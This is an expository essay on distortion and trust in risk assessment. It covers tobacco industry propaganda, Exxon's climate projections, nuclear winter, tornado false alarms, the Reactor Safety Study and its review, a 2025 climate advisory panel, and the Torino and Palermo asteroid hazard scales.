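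### Tobacco and the selective use of honest science

The tobacco industry succeeded partly by obscuring its own bias. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) summarises the history, drawing mostly on work by the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway. In December 1952 *Reader's Digest*, then the world's most widely circulated publication, ran an article on smoking and cancer. Six months later, doctors at the Sloan-Kettering hospital in New York finished a study in which mice painted with cigarette tar developed malignant tumours, and national newspapers reported it widely. The heads of six American tobacco companies hired a public relations firm and, at a meeting in December 1953, agreed to use science to counter the scientific findings.

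In 1954 the tobacco companies appointed a prominent geneticist, C. C. Little, to run a new Tobacco Industry Research Committee. The committee sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers a pamphlet that stressed the favourable research and questioned the rest. The industry's own scientists had already found a link between smoking and disease. A reader who took the committee for a neutral scientific body would have had no reason to discount the pamphlet.

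It is hard to say how much the tobacco companies' propaganda delayed action against smoking. Many doctors and legislators smoked, and the companies gave money to politicians, so policy might have moved slowly even without it. Weatherall and colleagues therefore built a computer model in which they could add or remove the propaganda while keeping everything else the same.

In the model, scientists compare an established treatment that works half the time with a new one that works slightly more often. Each round, the scientists who think the new one is better try it a set number of times and share the results with colleagues, and all of them update their beliefs by the rules of probability. Policymakers do no research, begin sceptical of the new treatment, and learn from a few of the scientists. A propagandist who wants them to prefer the worse treatment looks through all the scientists' results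 each round and sends them only those that happen to favour it.

In many runs of this set-up, the scientists became nearly certain of the truth while the policymakers became nearly certain of the opposite, even though nobody fabricated data or ran a bad experiment.

The propagandist relies on the chance variation in small studies. If the new treatment works 55 per cent of the time, about 26 per cent of honest ten-patient studies will record fewer than five successes, making the old treatment look better. With 100 patients per study the share falls to about 13 per cent, and with 1,000 to less than one in a thousand. Weatherall and colleagues found that policymakers were hardest to mislead when the studies and the difference between the treatments were large, and when they consulted many scientists directly. Enlarging the scientific community did not help policymakers who still consulted the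 same number of scientists. It often made things worse, because the extra scientists also produced more misleading results for the propagandist to pass on.

Weatherall and colleagues also looked at a propagandist who pays for research and publishes only the convenient results. A single study of 1,000 trials of the new treatment would almost certainly give the right answer, leaving the propagandist nothing convenient to publish. If the propagandist splits the trials into 1,000 studies of one patient each, the treatment will fail in about 450 of them. Publishing only those would make it look as though the treatment never works.

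The result depends on the simulated policymakers treating whatever reaches them as a fair sample. A policymaker who knew how the propagandist chose its studies would discount them. Policymakers could also count the same study twice, once from the scientist and again from the propagandist, which increased the propagandist's influence. When Weatherall and colleagues removed the double counting, that influence shrank but the pattern stayed much the same. The model shows that this kind of campaign can work, and under what conditions, but it cannot show how many years the tobacco campaign gained.

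Well-meaning people can produce a milder version of the same effect. From 1949 to 1987 the US Federal Communications Commission required broadcasters to cover controversial subjects in a balanced way, and Oreskes and Conway argued that the tobacco industry used the rule to get its science on the air. Weatherall and colleagues replaced the propagandist in their model with a journalist who reports one result from each side every round, regardless of how many each side has, and found that policymakers reached the truth more slowly. This is consistent with Krishna and Morgan's finding, because their opposed advisers answer each other's specific claims, whereas the journalist discards information about how much evidence each side has.

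### What Exxon's scientists expected

Oil companies also had better information than their public statements suggested. Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023), in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, collected every global warming projection they could find in ExxonMobil's internal documents and scientific papers from 1977 to 2003. They found 16, in seven internal memos and five peer-reviewed papers. The company's scientists had produced 12 of them with models they built or ran, usually with academic colleagues, and had taken the rest from other researchers.

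Supran and colleagues compared each projection with the temperatures that followed, and counted it as accurate if the two agreed within the margin of error. Ten of the 16 projections (63 per cent) were accurate. If all the projections in one graph or table count as a single forecast, the figure is 10 out of 12 (83 per cent). Adjusting for differences between the greenhouse gas levels the scientists assumed and those that occurred gives results between these two percentages. On average, the scientists projected warming of 0.20 ± 0.04 °C per decade, which matches the independent projections of the period.

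Exxon's projections had an average skill score of 67 per cent, where 100 per cent is perfect and zero is no better than assuming that temperatures would never change. Projections from the company's own models averaged 72 to 75 per cent. The warming forecasts that the NASA scientist James Hansen gave Congress in 1988 scored between 38 and 66 per cent on the simpler of the two measures used. Exxon's scientists also correctly predicted that human-caused warming would become detectable around 2000, give or take five years.

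In 2000 ExxonMobil's chief executive, Lee Raymond, wrote that there was not "a sufficient scientific understanding of climate change to make reasonable predictions". The company was still stressing gaps in climate models on its website in 2007. In 2013 Raymond's successor, Rex Tillerson, spoke of uncertainty about the principal drivers of climate change.

Supran and colleagues have a stake in the dispute. The paper discloses that two of them have given expert advice in some of the lawsuits against oil companies and have supported campaigns for investors to sell oil company shares. Readers can allow for this because the paper names the documents and sets out the calculations. A fairer objection is that a forecast can turn out right even though its author had good reason to doubt it at the time. Exxon's scientists did attach error bars to most of their projections, and the earliest, from 1977,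 overestimated the warming. But some of their central estimates were published in peer-reviewed papers, and the executives were still describing prediction as hopeless after temperatures had risen roughly as projected for two decades.

### Nuclear winter and the charge of exaggeration

Parties who benefit from doubt about a risk often accuse scientists of exaggerating it, and sometimes scientists do exaggerate. The long dispute over nuclear winter shows how hard it can be to tell whether such an accusation is true.

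The nuclear winter hypothesis is that nuclear explosions would start fires in cities that send soot high into the air. Rain removes soot from the lower atmosphere fairly quickly, but soot that reaches the stratosphere can stay there for years, blocking sunlight and cooling the ground enough to ruin harvests even in countries far from the war. In December 1983, Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three colleagues published calculations in *Science*. They found that land temperatures could fall to between −15 and −25 °C after an exchange of several thousand megatons, and that about 100 megatons exploded over large cities might be enough to bring freezing weather in summer.

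Their model represented the atmosphere as a single column of air, so it could not simulate winds bringing warmth from the oceans. Later models included these winds and estimated less cooling. In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider of the US National Center for Atmospheric Research wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that the result would be more like autumn than winter, though still dangerous for agriculture. According to Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, the large official studies of the 1980s also moderated the most extreme predictions but supported the general conclusion that a major war would cause catastrophic cooling.

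Both sides had a stake in the answer. Sagan argued that a country that launched a successful first strike might be destroyed by the climate it had created, so nuclear winter undermined a strategy he opposed. Edward Teller worked at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons and stood to gain from the military build-up that Sagan's argument threatened. Teller called Sagan a "propagandizer". He didn't deny that cooling was possible, but said there were too many uncertainties to know.

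The 1983 team had described its assumptions, and its estimates fell because better models became available, as is normal in science. The charge of exaggeration is stronger against how Sagan presented the work. He described it in *Parade*, a mass-circulation Sunday newspaper magazine, before *Science* had printed the paper, and he drew conclusions about arsenals from a threshold based on one simple model. In 1991 he warned that smoke from burning Kuwaiti oil wells might disrupt farming across much of South Asia. Little of the smoke rose high enough to do this, and he later acknowledged the mistake. The episode damaged his credibility, although burning oil wells are a poor test of the effects of a burning city.

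Scientists are still divided by employer. Researchers at universities and civilian agencies returned to the subject in 2007. They found that a war between India and Pakistan could cool the whole planet enough to cause harm, and that one between Russia and the United States could still cool it on the scale of the last ice age. Scientists at the weapons laboratories, who resumed publishing on the subject around 2017, find smaller effects and emphasise the uncertainties. Ross sides with the civilian researchers and complains that the laboratories don't collaborate with them, but he accepts that neither group was politically neutral at the start and that many of the technical doubts are real.

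Congress asked for an independent review, which appeared in June 2025 as the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War*. The committee did no modelling and did not estimate how cold it would get. It proposed four scenarios for future studies to share, three with 2,000, 400 and 150 warheads and one with a single detonation. It found that many earlier studies had assumed tens of thousands of powerful warheads, far more than countries now have, and that some had assumed countries would fire their whole arsenals when about half was more likely. Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects* reported that the presenters wanted researchers to study the range of possible outcomes and concentrate less on extreme cases.

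These criticisms favour lower estimates, but the committee did not conclude that the danger was small. It found large uncertainties about how much of a modern city would burn, how much soot the fires would make, how high the soot would rise and how fast rain would remove it. The first two depend on facts about buildings that nobody has mapped well. The committee recommended that research groups run their models on the same inputs and compare the results, as climate scientists already do. Its review excluded radioactive fallout, as Congress had specified. A United Nations panel is examining the physical effects and social consequences of nuclear war and should report in 2027. The report will be the first UN study of the environmental effects since 1988.

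Much of the argument is narrower than the rhetoric makes it seem. The existing studies largely agree that the world would cool substantially if a great deal of soot reached the upper atmosphere, but they disagree about whether that much soot would get there. Researchers can work on this question with fire experiments, better maps of what cities contain and shared models, whatever they think of nuclear strategy.

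### Whether false alarms make people stop listening

Sagan's Kuwait forecast was a false alarm. Officials often fear that false alarms will lead people to ignore the next warning, and some minimise a risk for that reason. The best evidence on whether false alarms have this effect comes from weather warnings, which are frequent enough for researchers to tally.

In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared American tornadoes in areas with different false alarm ratios, meaning the share of warnings after which no tornado came. Other things being equal, tornadoes killed and injured more people where the ratio was higher. An increase of one standard deviation, a measure of how much the ratio varied from place to place, was associated with 12 to 29 per cent more deaths and 14 to 32 per cent more injuries.

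Other studies found that false alarms had little effect. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter (1998) questioned South Carolina residents after two hurricanes in 1996 prompted evacuation orders but came ashore elsewhere, and found that the false alarms had little influence on whether people left the next time. JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto (2019) surveyed more than 4,000 people in the south-eastern United States and found that the actual false alarm ratio in a person's county did not predict whether they took shelter. People also had a poor idea of what the ratio was.

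These results are hard to combine. Simmons and Sutter counted casualties, which matter most, but could not observe why people failed to take shelter, and places with many false alarms may differ in ways their data missed. The surveys covered behaviour directly but relied on what people remembered or said they would do. A cautious reading is that false alarms can do harm but don't always, and that officials are wrong to assume the public will stop listening after one or two. The evidence also transfers poorly to catastrophic risks. A household may hear several tornado warnings in a year, while a government may hear one warning of a severe pandemic in a decade and has advisers who can investigate why the last one proved false.

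A false alarm does not prove that an assessor exaggerated the risk. If forecasters warn whenever they see a 25 per cent chance of a tornado, three out of four of their warnings will be false alarms even if their estimates are perfect. Such a low threshold is sensible when taking shelter is easy and the storm could kill. For a catastrophe, the threshold may be far lower. If an assessor correctly gives each of a hundred independent threats a 1 per cent chance of disaster, there is a 37 per cent chance that none of the disasters happens. All hundred warnings would then be false alarms, even though the assessor had not overstated any of the risks.

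An assessor exaggerates when the stated probability is higher than the evidence supports. Where warnings are frequent, outsiders can check for this by counting how often the harm follows warnings given at 25 per cent. If it follows one time in twenty, the forecasters are overstating the risk, whether they mean to or not. Rare disasters produce too few warnings for this check, so outsiders have to examine whether the reasoning supported the figure when the assessor gave it. If the assessor warned only that a disaster "could" happen, there is no figure to check, and outsiders can't show whether the warning was exaggerated or honest.

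### Telling distortion from disagreement

The clearest sign of distortion is a party that says one thing in private and another in public, but outsiders usually discover this too late. The tobacco companies' documents came out in lawsuits in the 1990s, four decades after their pamphlet, and journalists found Exxon's memos in 2015. Outsiders need signs they can look for while the dispute continues.

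One way to detect exaggeration or minimisation is to look at how a party handles results that don't suit it. An honest advocate can usually say how many studies exist, how large they are and how many point the other way. If a party keeps citing the same few small studies and will not give the total, Weatherall and colleagues' model gives reason to be suspicious, even if every study is genuine. Official bodies can also report their own work selectively. The summary of a 1975 American reactor study, for example, was more reassuring than the full analysis justified.

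Another test is whether a party applies the same standard to evidence on both sides, as the National Research Council committee wanted agencies to do with chemicals. A party that dismisses computer models when they predict harm but relies on them when they predict none fails this test.

People who honestly disagree can generally name the fact that divides them and say what finding would change their minds. In the nuclear winter dispute, that fact is how much soot would reach the stratosphere. A party that only repeats that the science is uncertain, and never says which measurement would reduce the uncertainty, may not want it reduced. Another sign of honesty is whether people revise their claims when new evidence arrives. Climate researchers lowered their estimates of nuclear winter within three years, even though this somewhat weakened the political case that several of them supported. Exxon's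 executives kept stressing the same doubts for more than a decade while the evidence against those doubts grew.

A stake in the outcome is weaker evidence of distortion than people tend to think, because critics can find a motive for any statement. They accuse AI companies both of hiding the dangers of their products and of advertising them. It is more useful to ask whether a statement serves the speaker's interest or goes against it. Exxon's 1982 climate projections, which the company marked as proprietary, came from scientists whose employer would have preferred a lower figure. If governments had seen the projections then, they would have had good reason to give them more weight than similar figures from a campaign group.

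## Deciding who carries out the assessment

Readers can look for signs of distortion only after an assessment is published, but a government that commissions one can act earlier by choosing assessors whom the opposing parties have less reason to suspect. Such assessors are hard to find because many of the people competent to estimate a danger work for the industry or agency that creates it. In American reactor safety, a promoter of nuclear power, a group of outside reviewers and an independent regulator all handled the same method within a few years, so their effects on it can be compared.

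### A promoter studies its own technology

From 1954, American law required the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both to encourage private companies to build nuclear power stations and to protect the public from them. In 1957, Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated for the AEC that the worst reactor accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in damage. Wellock (2021), in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, recounts that opponents of nuclear power seized on these figures and that the AEC made refuting them a priority. The AEC did not publish a 1965 update, which raised the estimate to perhaps 45,000 deaths because reactors had grown larger.

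Officials hoped to put these numbers in context by showing that a major accident was unlikely. One early calculation implied that such an accident would happen no more than once in 500 years of reactor operation, which would still have allowed two a year in a fleet of 1,000 reactors. Another put the yearly chance between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻¹⁶. The AEC's staff considered both estimates useless, and through the 1960s the agency relied on its engineers to judge which accidents were credible.

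The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) returned to calculating risk when its authority was failing. In 1971 a federal court ordered it to consider a wider range of hazards in its environmental statements. At hearings the next year, opponents accused the AEC of silencing a staff member who disagreed with it, and even its supporters in Congress talked of breaking it up.

The historian Theodore Porter argued in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) that officials whom people trust can decide by judgement, while officials under attack turn to published calculation because they can't rely on their own standing. A fixed rule applied to figures seems to leave little room for favouritism, and strangers can check the result. Porter's main American example was the Army Corps of Engineers, which made its cost-benefit analysis of dams and flood defences more formal as rival agencies and other opponents challenged its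 projects. French state engineers, whose position was more secure, felt less need to bind themselves to fixed rules.

Porter's argument fits the AEC closely. It explains why the agency wanted probabilities in 1972 even though its own technical adviser, Stephen Hanauer, asked, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" The argument does not imply that those probabilities would be reliable.

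The AEC recruited Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to give the study some independence. The agency's general manager expected him to "bury" the Brookhaven study. James Ramey, an influential commissioner, joked that he would oppose the new study if it showed the loss of a single life. Ramey also added a section comparing reactor accidents with familiar risks such as car and air travel, which became the final report's executive summary. In September 1973, almost a year before the draft appeared, Rasmussen told Congress that he expected the study to be "fairly favorable" to nuclear power.

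### Estimating an accident from its parts

Rasmussen's method, probabilistic risk assessment, estimates the chance of an accident nobody has seen from the chances of smaller failures that engineers have seen. For a hypothetical reactor, the analyst might start with a burst pipe, which has a 0.01 chance of happening each year, and then ask what else would have to go wrong. The emergency cooling fails once in every 1,000 times the plant needs it, and without cooling the core melts. Containment, the strong building around the reactor, fails to hold the radioactive material in one meltdown out of ten.

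| After the pipe bursts | Calculation | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling works | 0.01 × 0.999 | about 1 in 100 |
| Cooling fails, containment holds | 0.01 × 0.001 × 0.9 | 9 in a million |
| Cooling and containment both fail | 0.01 × 0.001 × 0.1 | 1 in a million |

Engineers call this branching sequence an event tree. The figure of 0.001 for the cooling would come from a fault tree, which works backwards from a failure to its possible causes. If the cooling stops when the power fails or when both pumps break, the analyst multiplies the chances of the two pump failures and adds the chance of losing power. A full study repeats this for every initiating fault the analysts can think of and adds up the results.

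The advantage is that nobody has to wait a million years for evidence. In a fleet of 100 such reactors, a pipe would burst about once a year, so engineers could count the bursts and test the cooling pumps thousands of times.

The multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent. Suppose the cooling in this reactor fails only when its electrical supply fails, and the valves that seal the containment need the same supply. The cooling still fails once in 1,000 times, so tests of the cooling alone would not reveal the problem. But whenever the cooling fails, the containment fails too. The last factor in the calculation is then 1 instead of 0.1, and the chance of a release is 10 in a million, ten times the original estimate. Even if only one cooling failure in ten had this common cause, the estimate would nearly double.

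A single cause can disable several safety systems at once, as happened at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama. A fire broke out there on 22 March 1975 and burned for seven hours. *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel 2016), a history for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), reports that the fire affected more than 1,600 electrical cables, 628 of them important to safety. Systems that designers had meant to be independent failed together, and the operators had to improvise to shut the reactor down.

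### What the outside reviewers found

Rasmussen's team issued a draft of the Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400) in August 1974 and the final version in October 1975. By then Congress had abolished the AEC and given its regulatory work to the NRC, which had no duty to promote nuclear power. The draft put the chance of a serious accident at about one in 17,000 per reactor per year, nearly sixty times the one in a million that officials had long assumed. Most of the risk came from small leaks, human error and common-cause failures, whereas designers had focused on the sudden rupture of a large pipe. Choosing the assessor therefore did not guarantee the AEC the result it wanted. The AEC's influence was clearer in the executive summary, the part most people read.

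Critics attacked the study so fiercely that in March 1977 Representative Morris Udall asked the NRC to have an independent group write a new summary. The NRC instead appointed seven experts under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the whole study. It chose them for their technical competence, and they included past critics, past defenders and people who had taken no part in the argument. The group reported its findings after a year in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978).

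The reviewers found the logic of event trees and fault trees sound, and they concluded that the study had made reactor safety a more rational subject by showing which sequences of failures mattered most. They wanted the NRC to use the method more widely wherever it had enough data.

The group was much more critical of the study's numbers. It was certain that the study had greatly understated its margins of error, but could not say whether the estimated chance of a meltdown was too high or too low, because some mistakes raised the estimate and others lowered it. The study underestimated operators' ability to improvise, as they had at Browns Ferry. It also dealt poorly with failures that had a common cause, and the group did not believe its conclusion that fires and earthquakes added almost nothing to the risk.

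One example of what the reviewers meant by bad statistics is a calculation about the Browns Ferry fire. Operators lost the last four pressure relief valves after five and a half hours because they had used up the compressed air that worked them. Rasmussen's team treated the loss as a random event with an average waiting time of five and a half hours, and calculated a 63 per cent chance that the valves would have failed sooner, when the reactor was in more danger. Lewis and his colleagues pointed out that, by the same formula, a car that had just run 250 miles on a full tank would have a 15 per cent chance of running 500 on the next.

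The choice of specialists also affected the stated uncertainty. The reviewers thought that the people who estimated deaths from radiation had worked honestly but did not represent the full range of scientific opinion, and so gave too narrow a range. To cover most of the scholarly disagreement about cancers that appear years after low doses, the upper limit would have had to be about five times the study's figures.

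Few outsiders could have found such problems. The report was nearly a foot thick, its pages were not numbered consecutively, and readers had to trace a calculation from one appendix to another. That undermined the reason Porter gave for publishing calculations, since distrustful readers have little cause to believe figures they can't follow.

The executive summary, which the group found "generally soothing", compared prompt deaths from reactor accidents with deaths from cars, aircraft and hurricanes. It gave little prominence to the main report's estimates of later cancers and contaminated land, and did not stress how uncertain the reactor figures were.

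One member, Frank von Hippel, doubted in a footnote that the method could ever give high confidence that meltdowns were much rarer than experience alone could show. The largest commercial reactors had then run for a total of about 300 reactor-years without a meltdown. That was only enough to show, at the 95 per cent confidence level, that the yearly chance of a meltdown was below about 1 in 100 for each reactor.

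In January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary. It also called the peer review inadequate and warned against using the study's absolute risk figures uncritically. It did not reject the method, but newspapers reported that the agency had revoked its support for the study. Tom Murley, who had helped Rasmussen set up the study, later recalled "a chilling effect on the staff", according to the NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study*.

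### Three Mile Island and the method's recovery

Two months later, on 28 March 1979, a pump failed at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve opened correctly but then failed to close, letting cooling water escape. Misled by ambiguous instruments, the operators shut down pumps that the reactor needed, and part of the core melted. Rasmussen's team had ranked this kind of accident, a small leak made worse by human error, among the most important.

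The study's analysts had identified the weakness, though they had not predicted this exact sequence and the comparable reactor they examined came from another manufacturer. They had also expected the containment to hold in most meltdowns, as it did here. Six months before the accident, Lewis and his colleagues had complained that the NRC's research and regulation did not adequately reflect the study's findings about small leaks and operators' mistakes.

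Two inquiries then recommended more work of this kind, as the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Perspective on NRC's PRA Policy Statement* (2006) recounts. A presidential commission under John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College, called for continuing studies of the probability and consequences of accidents. The NRC's own inquiry, led by Mitchell Rogovin, criticised the agency for being slow to use the method. Researchers began to fill the gaps that Lewis's group had listed, including earthquakes, fires and human error. In 1988 the NRC asked every plant to look for its own weaknesses. In 1990 it published new assessments of five plants, which put the yearly chance of a core melt between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000.

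The recovery was still incomplete in 1991, when the NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety complained that staff used probabilistic risk assessment inconsistently, especially in how they treated uncertainty. In a 1995 policy statement, the NRC told staff to use it more in all regulatory matters, as far as the methods and data allowed. The method was to complement the older rules, which require a plant to survive a fixed list of accidents and to have several layers of protection in case one fails. The NRC also said that supporting data should be publicly available.

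The timing and type of the accident at Three Mile Island were luck. If the next serious accident had been another cable fire, it would have exposed one of the study's weak points. Three Mile Island supported the study's ranking of dangers much better than its estimate of their size. If the probability of a meltdown was one in 17,000 per reactor-year, as the study estimated, the chance of any meltdown in the first 500 reactor-years was about 3 per cent, so an accident this early was, if anything, a reason to suspect that the true risk was higher.

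Luck played a smaller part in the response of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Lewis's group had separated the sound method from the unreliable figures before the accident, so investigators could use the method without defending the executive summary. The group's criticisms were also specific enough for researchers to work on. According to the NRC's history, it helped that engineers no longer had to prove reactors were the safest of all technologies and could use the method to make them safer. The NRC has an interest in telling the story this way because it still uses the method, but the distinction between the method and the figures was already in the 1978 review. Trust recovered mostly among regulators and engineers. Wellock notes that public support for nuclear power had eroded throughout the 1970s.

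### What speaks for each kind of assessor

A promoter usually has the best access to data, designs and experienced staff. The Reactor Safety Study employed nearly 60 experts and cost several million dollars, resources that few outside bodies could have matched. Its analysts also reported findings that were awkward for the agency that hired them. The promoter did the most harm where it controlled the comparison and the summary. A government that has to rely on a promoter should at least give those two tasks to someone else, as Udall had asked.

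An independent agency has no product to sell, and it lasts long enough to correct a method and act on the results. But legal independence doesn't immediately change people's habits. Lewis and colleagues found that some NRC staff had become defensive, at worst to the point of a "siege mentality", and still stood by a calculation about control rods that the reviewers considered indefensible.

Outside reviewers have no earlier work of their own to protect. If they come from opposing sides, as Lewis's group did, their agreement is also more informative than agreement among allies. But they depend on the material available to them. After a year the group still could not estimate the risk any better, and none of its members specialized in human error. The group also observed that the reactor industry employed many of the people in the country who were competent to review such a study, and that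 they surely felt some inhibitions about doing so.

Insiders served the ozone treaty's technology panel well because their companies' interests differed and the cut already agreed gave them a reason to find substitutes. Neither was true of reactor manufacturers around 1970. The AEC wanted to know how likely a reactor was to fail to shut down when something went wrong. General Electric put the odds at less than 1 in 400 trillion, and all four American manufacturers said such an event was not credible. Experts in the United States, Canada and Britain estimated between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000. A panel of the four manufacturers would have been unanimous and of little use, much like the advisers with matching biases in Krishna and Morgan's model. But excluding industry would have lost useful expertise, because General Electric's engineers had correctly warned in the 1960s that the AEC was overlooking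 small mishaps that could lead to a serious accident.

An intergovernmental body is the strongest candidate to carry out an assessment when a danger crosses borders and ministers would distrust another country's experts. The ozone assessment and the IPCC both had the advantage of being intergovernmental, but governments are slow to agree on a text. An easier way to check an assessment is for another country to repeat the work. German researchers applied methods like Rasmussen's to the Biblis nuclear plant and, according to Bartel, got similar results.

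Governments should probably combine these arrangements for most catastrophic risks. Insiders can supply the data and do much of the calculation if people with opposing interests can inspect their work and an agency with no duty to promote the technology decides how to use the results.

### A hand-picked panel in 2025

US Energy Secretary Chris Wright personally selected five scientists who disputed established findings and formed them into a Climate Working Group for a Department of Energy report on climate change. He did this shortly after the White House dismissed more than 400 scientists working on the next National Climate Assessment, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Trump DOE's Climate Skepticism Effort Violated Federal Law, Judge Rules*.

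In its July 2025 report, the group claimed that the effects of greenhouse gases on the American climate were probably less severe than many scientists believe, according to S&P Global's *Environmental groups challenge climate study used to justify endangerment finding repeal* (2025). The head of the EPA cited the report to support a plan to repeal the endangerment finding, the agency's determination that greenhouse gases threaten public health and welfare. That finding is the legal basis for regulating them.

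More than 85 climate researchers, organised by Andrew Dessler and Robert Kopp, responded with a review of over 400 pages, accusing the group of using evidence selectively and misrepresenting it. In September the National Academies published their own assessment, concluding that the evidence of harm from greenhouse gases was beyond scientific dispute.

Two advocacy organisations, the Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists, had meanwhile sued under the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972, which requires committees that advise the government to have balanced membership and open meetings. The department replied that the group had only exchanged facts with an official, and that the case was moot because the group had disbanded. A federal judge, William Young, rejected both arguments. He ruled on 30 January 2026 that the department had broken the law, according to Bloomberg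 Government's *Climate Working Group Violated Federal Law, Court Declares* (2026). Records released on his orders indicated that the group had met in secret at least 18 times, according to TribLive's *Trump administration's climate skepticism effort violated federal law, judge rules*. The department did not dispute that the meetings had been closed and the membership one-sided, the International District Energy Association (2026) noted.

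The judge ruled on how the department had set up the panel, not on whether the panel's claims about the climate were right. The department has defended its effort as part of a "more science-based and less ideological conversation", in a statement quoted in Axios' *Battles aren't ending over DOE's contrarian climate science* (2025). Dissenters can find errors that a like-minded majority misses, which is a good reason to include some of them. The NRC appointed both critics and defenders of the Reactor Safety Study to Lewis's group, which published its charter and a list of its meetings. The two sides had to agree on a text that both could sign. In the Climate Working Group, nobody from the other side was present to object to a draft, and the detailed objections came only after the EPA had used the report.

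## Agreeing on a scale and on the point at which to act

Even well-chosen assessors can cause confusion if they describe a danger in their own words and nobody has agreed what to do when it reaches a given level. Astronomers who track asteroids learned this in 1998. They have since agreed on scales for describing the risk and thresholds for acting on it. In January 2025, an asteroid crossed one of those thresholds for the first time.

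### The scare of March 1998

In December 1997 a telescope in Arizona picked up 1997 XF11, an asteroid one or two kilometres across, big enough to threaten civilisation if it hit Earth. Brian Marsden directed the Minor Planet Center in Massachusetts, which collects the world's asteroid observations for the International Astronomical Union. On 11 March 1998, after new measurements changed his calculation of its orbit, he announced that the asteroid would pass about 46,000 km from Earth in October 2028. In a note for journalists, he called the chance of a collision "small", but "not entirely out of the question". Newspapers around the world put the story on their front pages.

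According to *1997XF11 and Its Possible Hazard to the Earth*, a status note from June 1998, Marsden had not calculated the chance of a collision. Chapman (1999) recounted in *The Asteroid/Comet Impact Hazard* that other astronomers estimated it from his announcement. They treated the uncertainty as a circle around the predicted position, asked what share of the circle Earth would fill, and got at least 1 in 1,000. The possible positions actually formed a long, narrow strip, and no part of it came within about 30,000 km of Earth's centre. Don Yeomans and Paul Chodas at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory had to ask Marsden for the latest observations, because he normally held new data back for a month. Within hours they found that the chance of a collision was effectively zero. Marsden withdrew the warning late on 12 March, citing images from 1990 that colleagues had just found in an archive.

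Clark Chapman, a planetary scientist who took part in the quarrel that followed, argued in *The Asteroid Impact Scare of Mid-March 1998* that the images had not been needed, because observations available by late December already ruled out an impact in 2028. He added that Marsden had announced his result without checking it with colleagues at other institutions. Marsden (1999) replied in *1997 XF11* that people looked for the old images only because of his announcement. The images also ruled out collisions after 2028, whose probability he put at up to 1 in 100,000. He had a point about the later years, but he could have asked astronomers for old images without sending reporters a note about a collision.

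In 1999 the International Astronomical Union set up a small panel to offer voluntary reviews of asteroid impact predictions within 72 hours, before anyone published them. Astronomers also adopted a common scale so that the next announcement would not depend on how one person chose to describe the risk.

### The Torino scale

Richard Binzel of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had spent several years proposing a hazard index. On an early five-point version, he rated the threat in Marsden's announcement at 3.5, higher than he had ever expected to see. A meeting in Turin in June 1999 accepted a revised version, which runs from 0 to 10 and is named after the city.

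Astronomers find an object's level by plotting its probability of collision against the energy of the impact, which depends on the object's mass and speed. Binzel divided the chart into numbered zones. The boundaries between zones slope at the lower levels, so a large asteroid reaches level 1 at a lower probability than a small one.

| Level | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | Practically no chance of collision, or an object too small to do damage |
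| 1 | A routine discovery with an extremely small chance of collision |
| 2 | A fairly close pass, with a collision very unlikely |
| 3–4 | At least a 1 per cent chance of local (3) or regional (4) destruction |
| 5–7 | A serious but uncertain threat of regional (5) or global (6 and 7) devastation |
| 8–10 | A certain collision, with local (8), regional (9) or global (10) destruction |

The level barely depends on when the impact would happen, provided it is within the next century. In 2005, astronomers softened some of the descriptions, changing the one for levels 2 to 4 from "meriting concern" to "meriting attention by astronomers".

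Any scale with steps can make a small disagreement look large. When three centres first assessed the asteroid 2024 YR4 in December 2024, their estimates of the chance of an impact were all around 0.05 per cent and within 20 per cent of one another. But two centres rated the asteroid at level 1 and the third rated it at level 0.

### The Palermo scale

Specialists need to rank hundreds of objects that all sit at level 0. Steven Chesley and Paul Chodas, with Milani, Valsecchi and Yeomans, proposed a continuous scale for this purpose in 2002. The Palermo scale compares a possible impact with the background risk, meaning the chance that some other object at least as energetic will hit Earth in the meantime:

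Palermo value = log₁₀ [ *P* / (*f* × *T*) ], where *f* = 0.03 × *E*^(−0.8)

*P* is the probability of the impact, *T* is the number of years until it would happen, *E* is its energy in megatons, and *f* is the yearly background rate of impacts of at least that energy. A value of 0 means the impact is as likely as the background risk, −2 means a hundredth as likely, and +2 means a hundred times as likely.

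The estimated probability that 2024 YR4 would hit Earth on 22 December 2032 peaked at 3.1 per cent on 18 February 2025, 7.84 years before the possible impact. A stony object 55 metres across, hitting at 17 km per second, would release about 7.8 megatons. For that energy, the formula gives a background rate of 0.0058 a year, or 0.0455 over the 7.84 years. Dividing 0.031 by 0.0455 gives 0.68, whose logarithm is −0.17. NASA published a value of −0.18, and rounding in the inputs could account for the difference.

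No one had estimates precise enough to justify the second decimal place. *Near Earth Asteroids*, by Kofler, the responsible official at the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs, gives an energy range of 2 to 30 megatons. The Palermo value would be −0.64 at the lower end and +0.30 at the upper.

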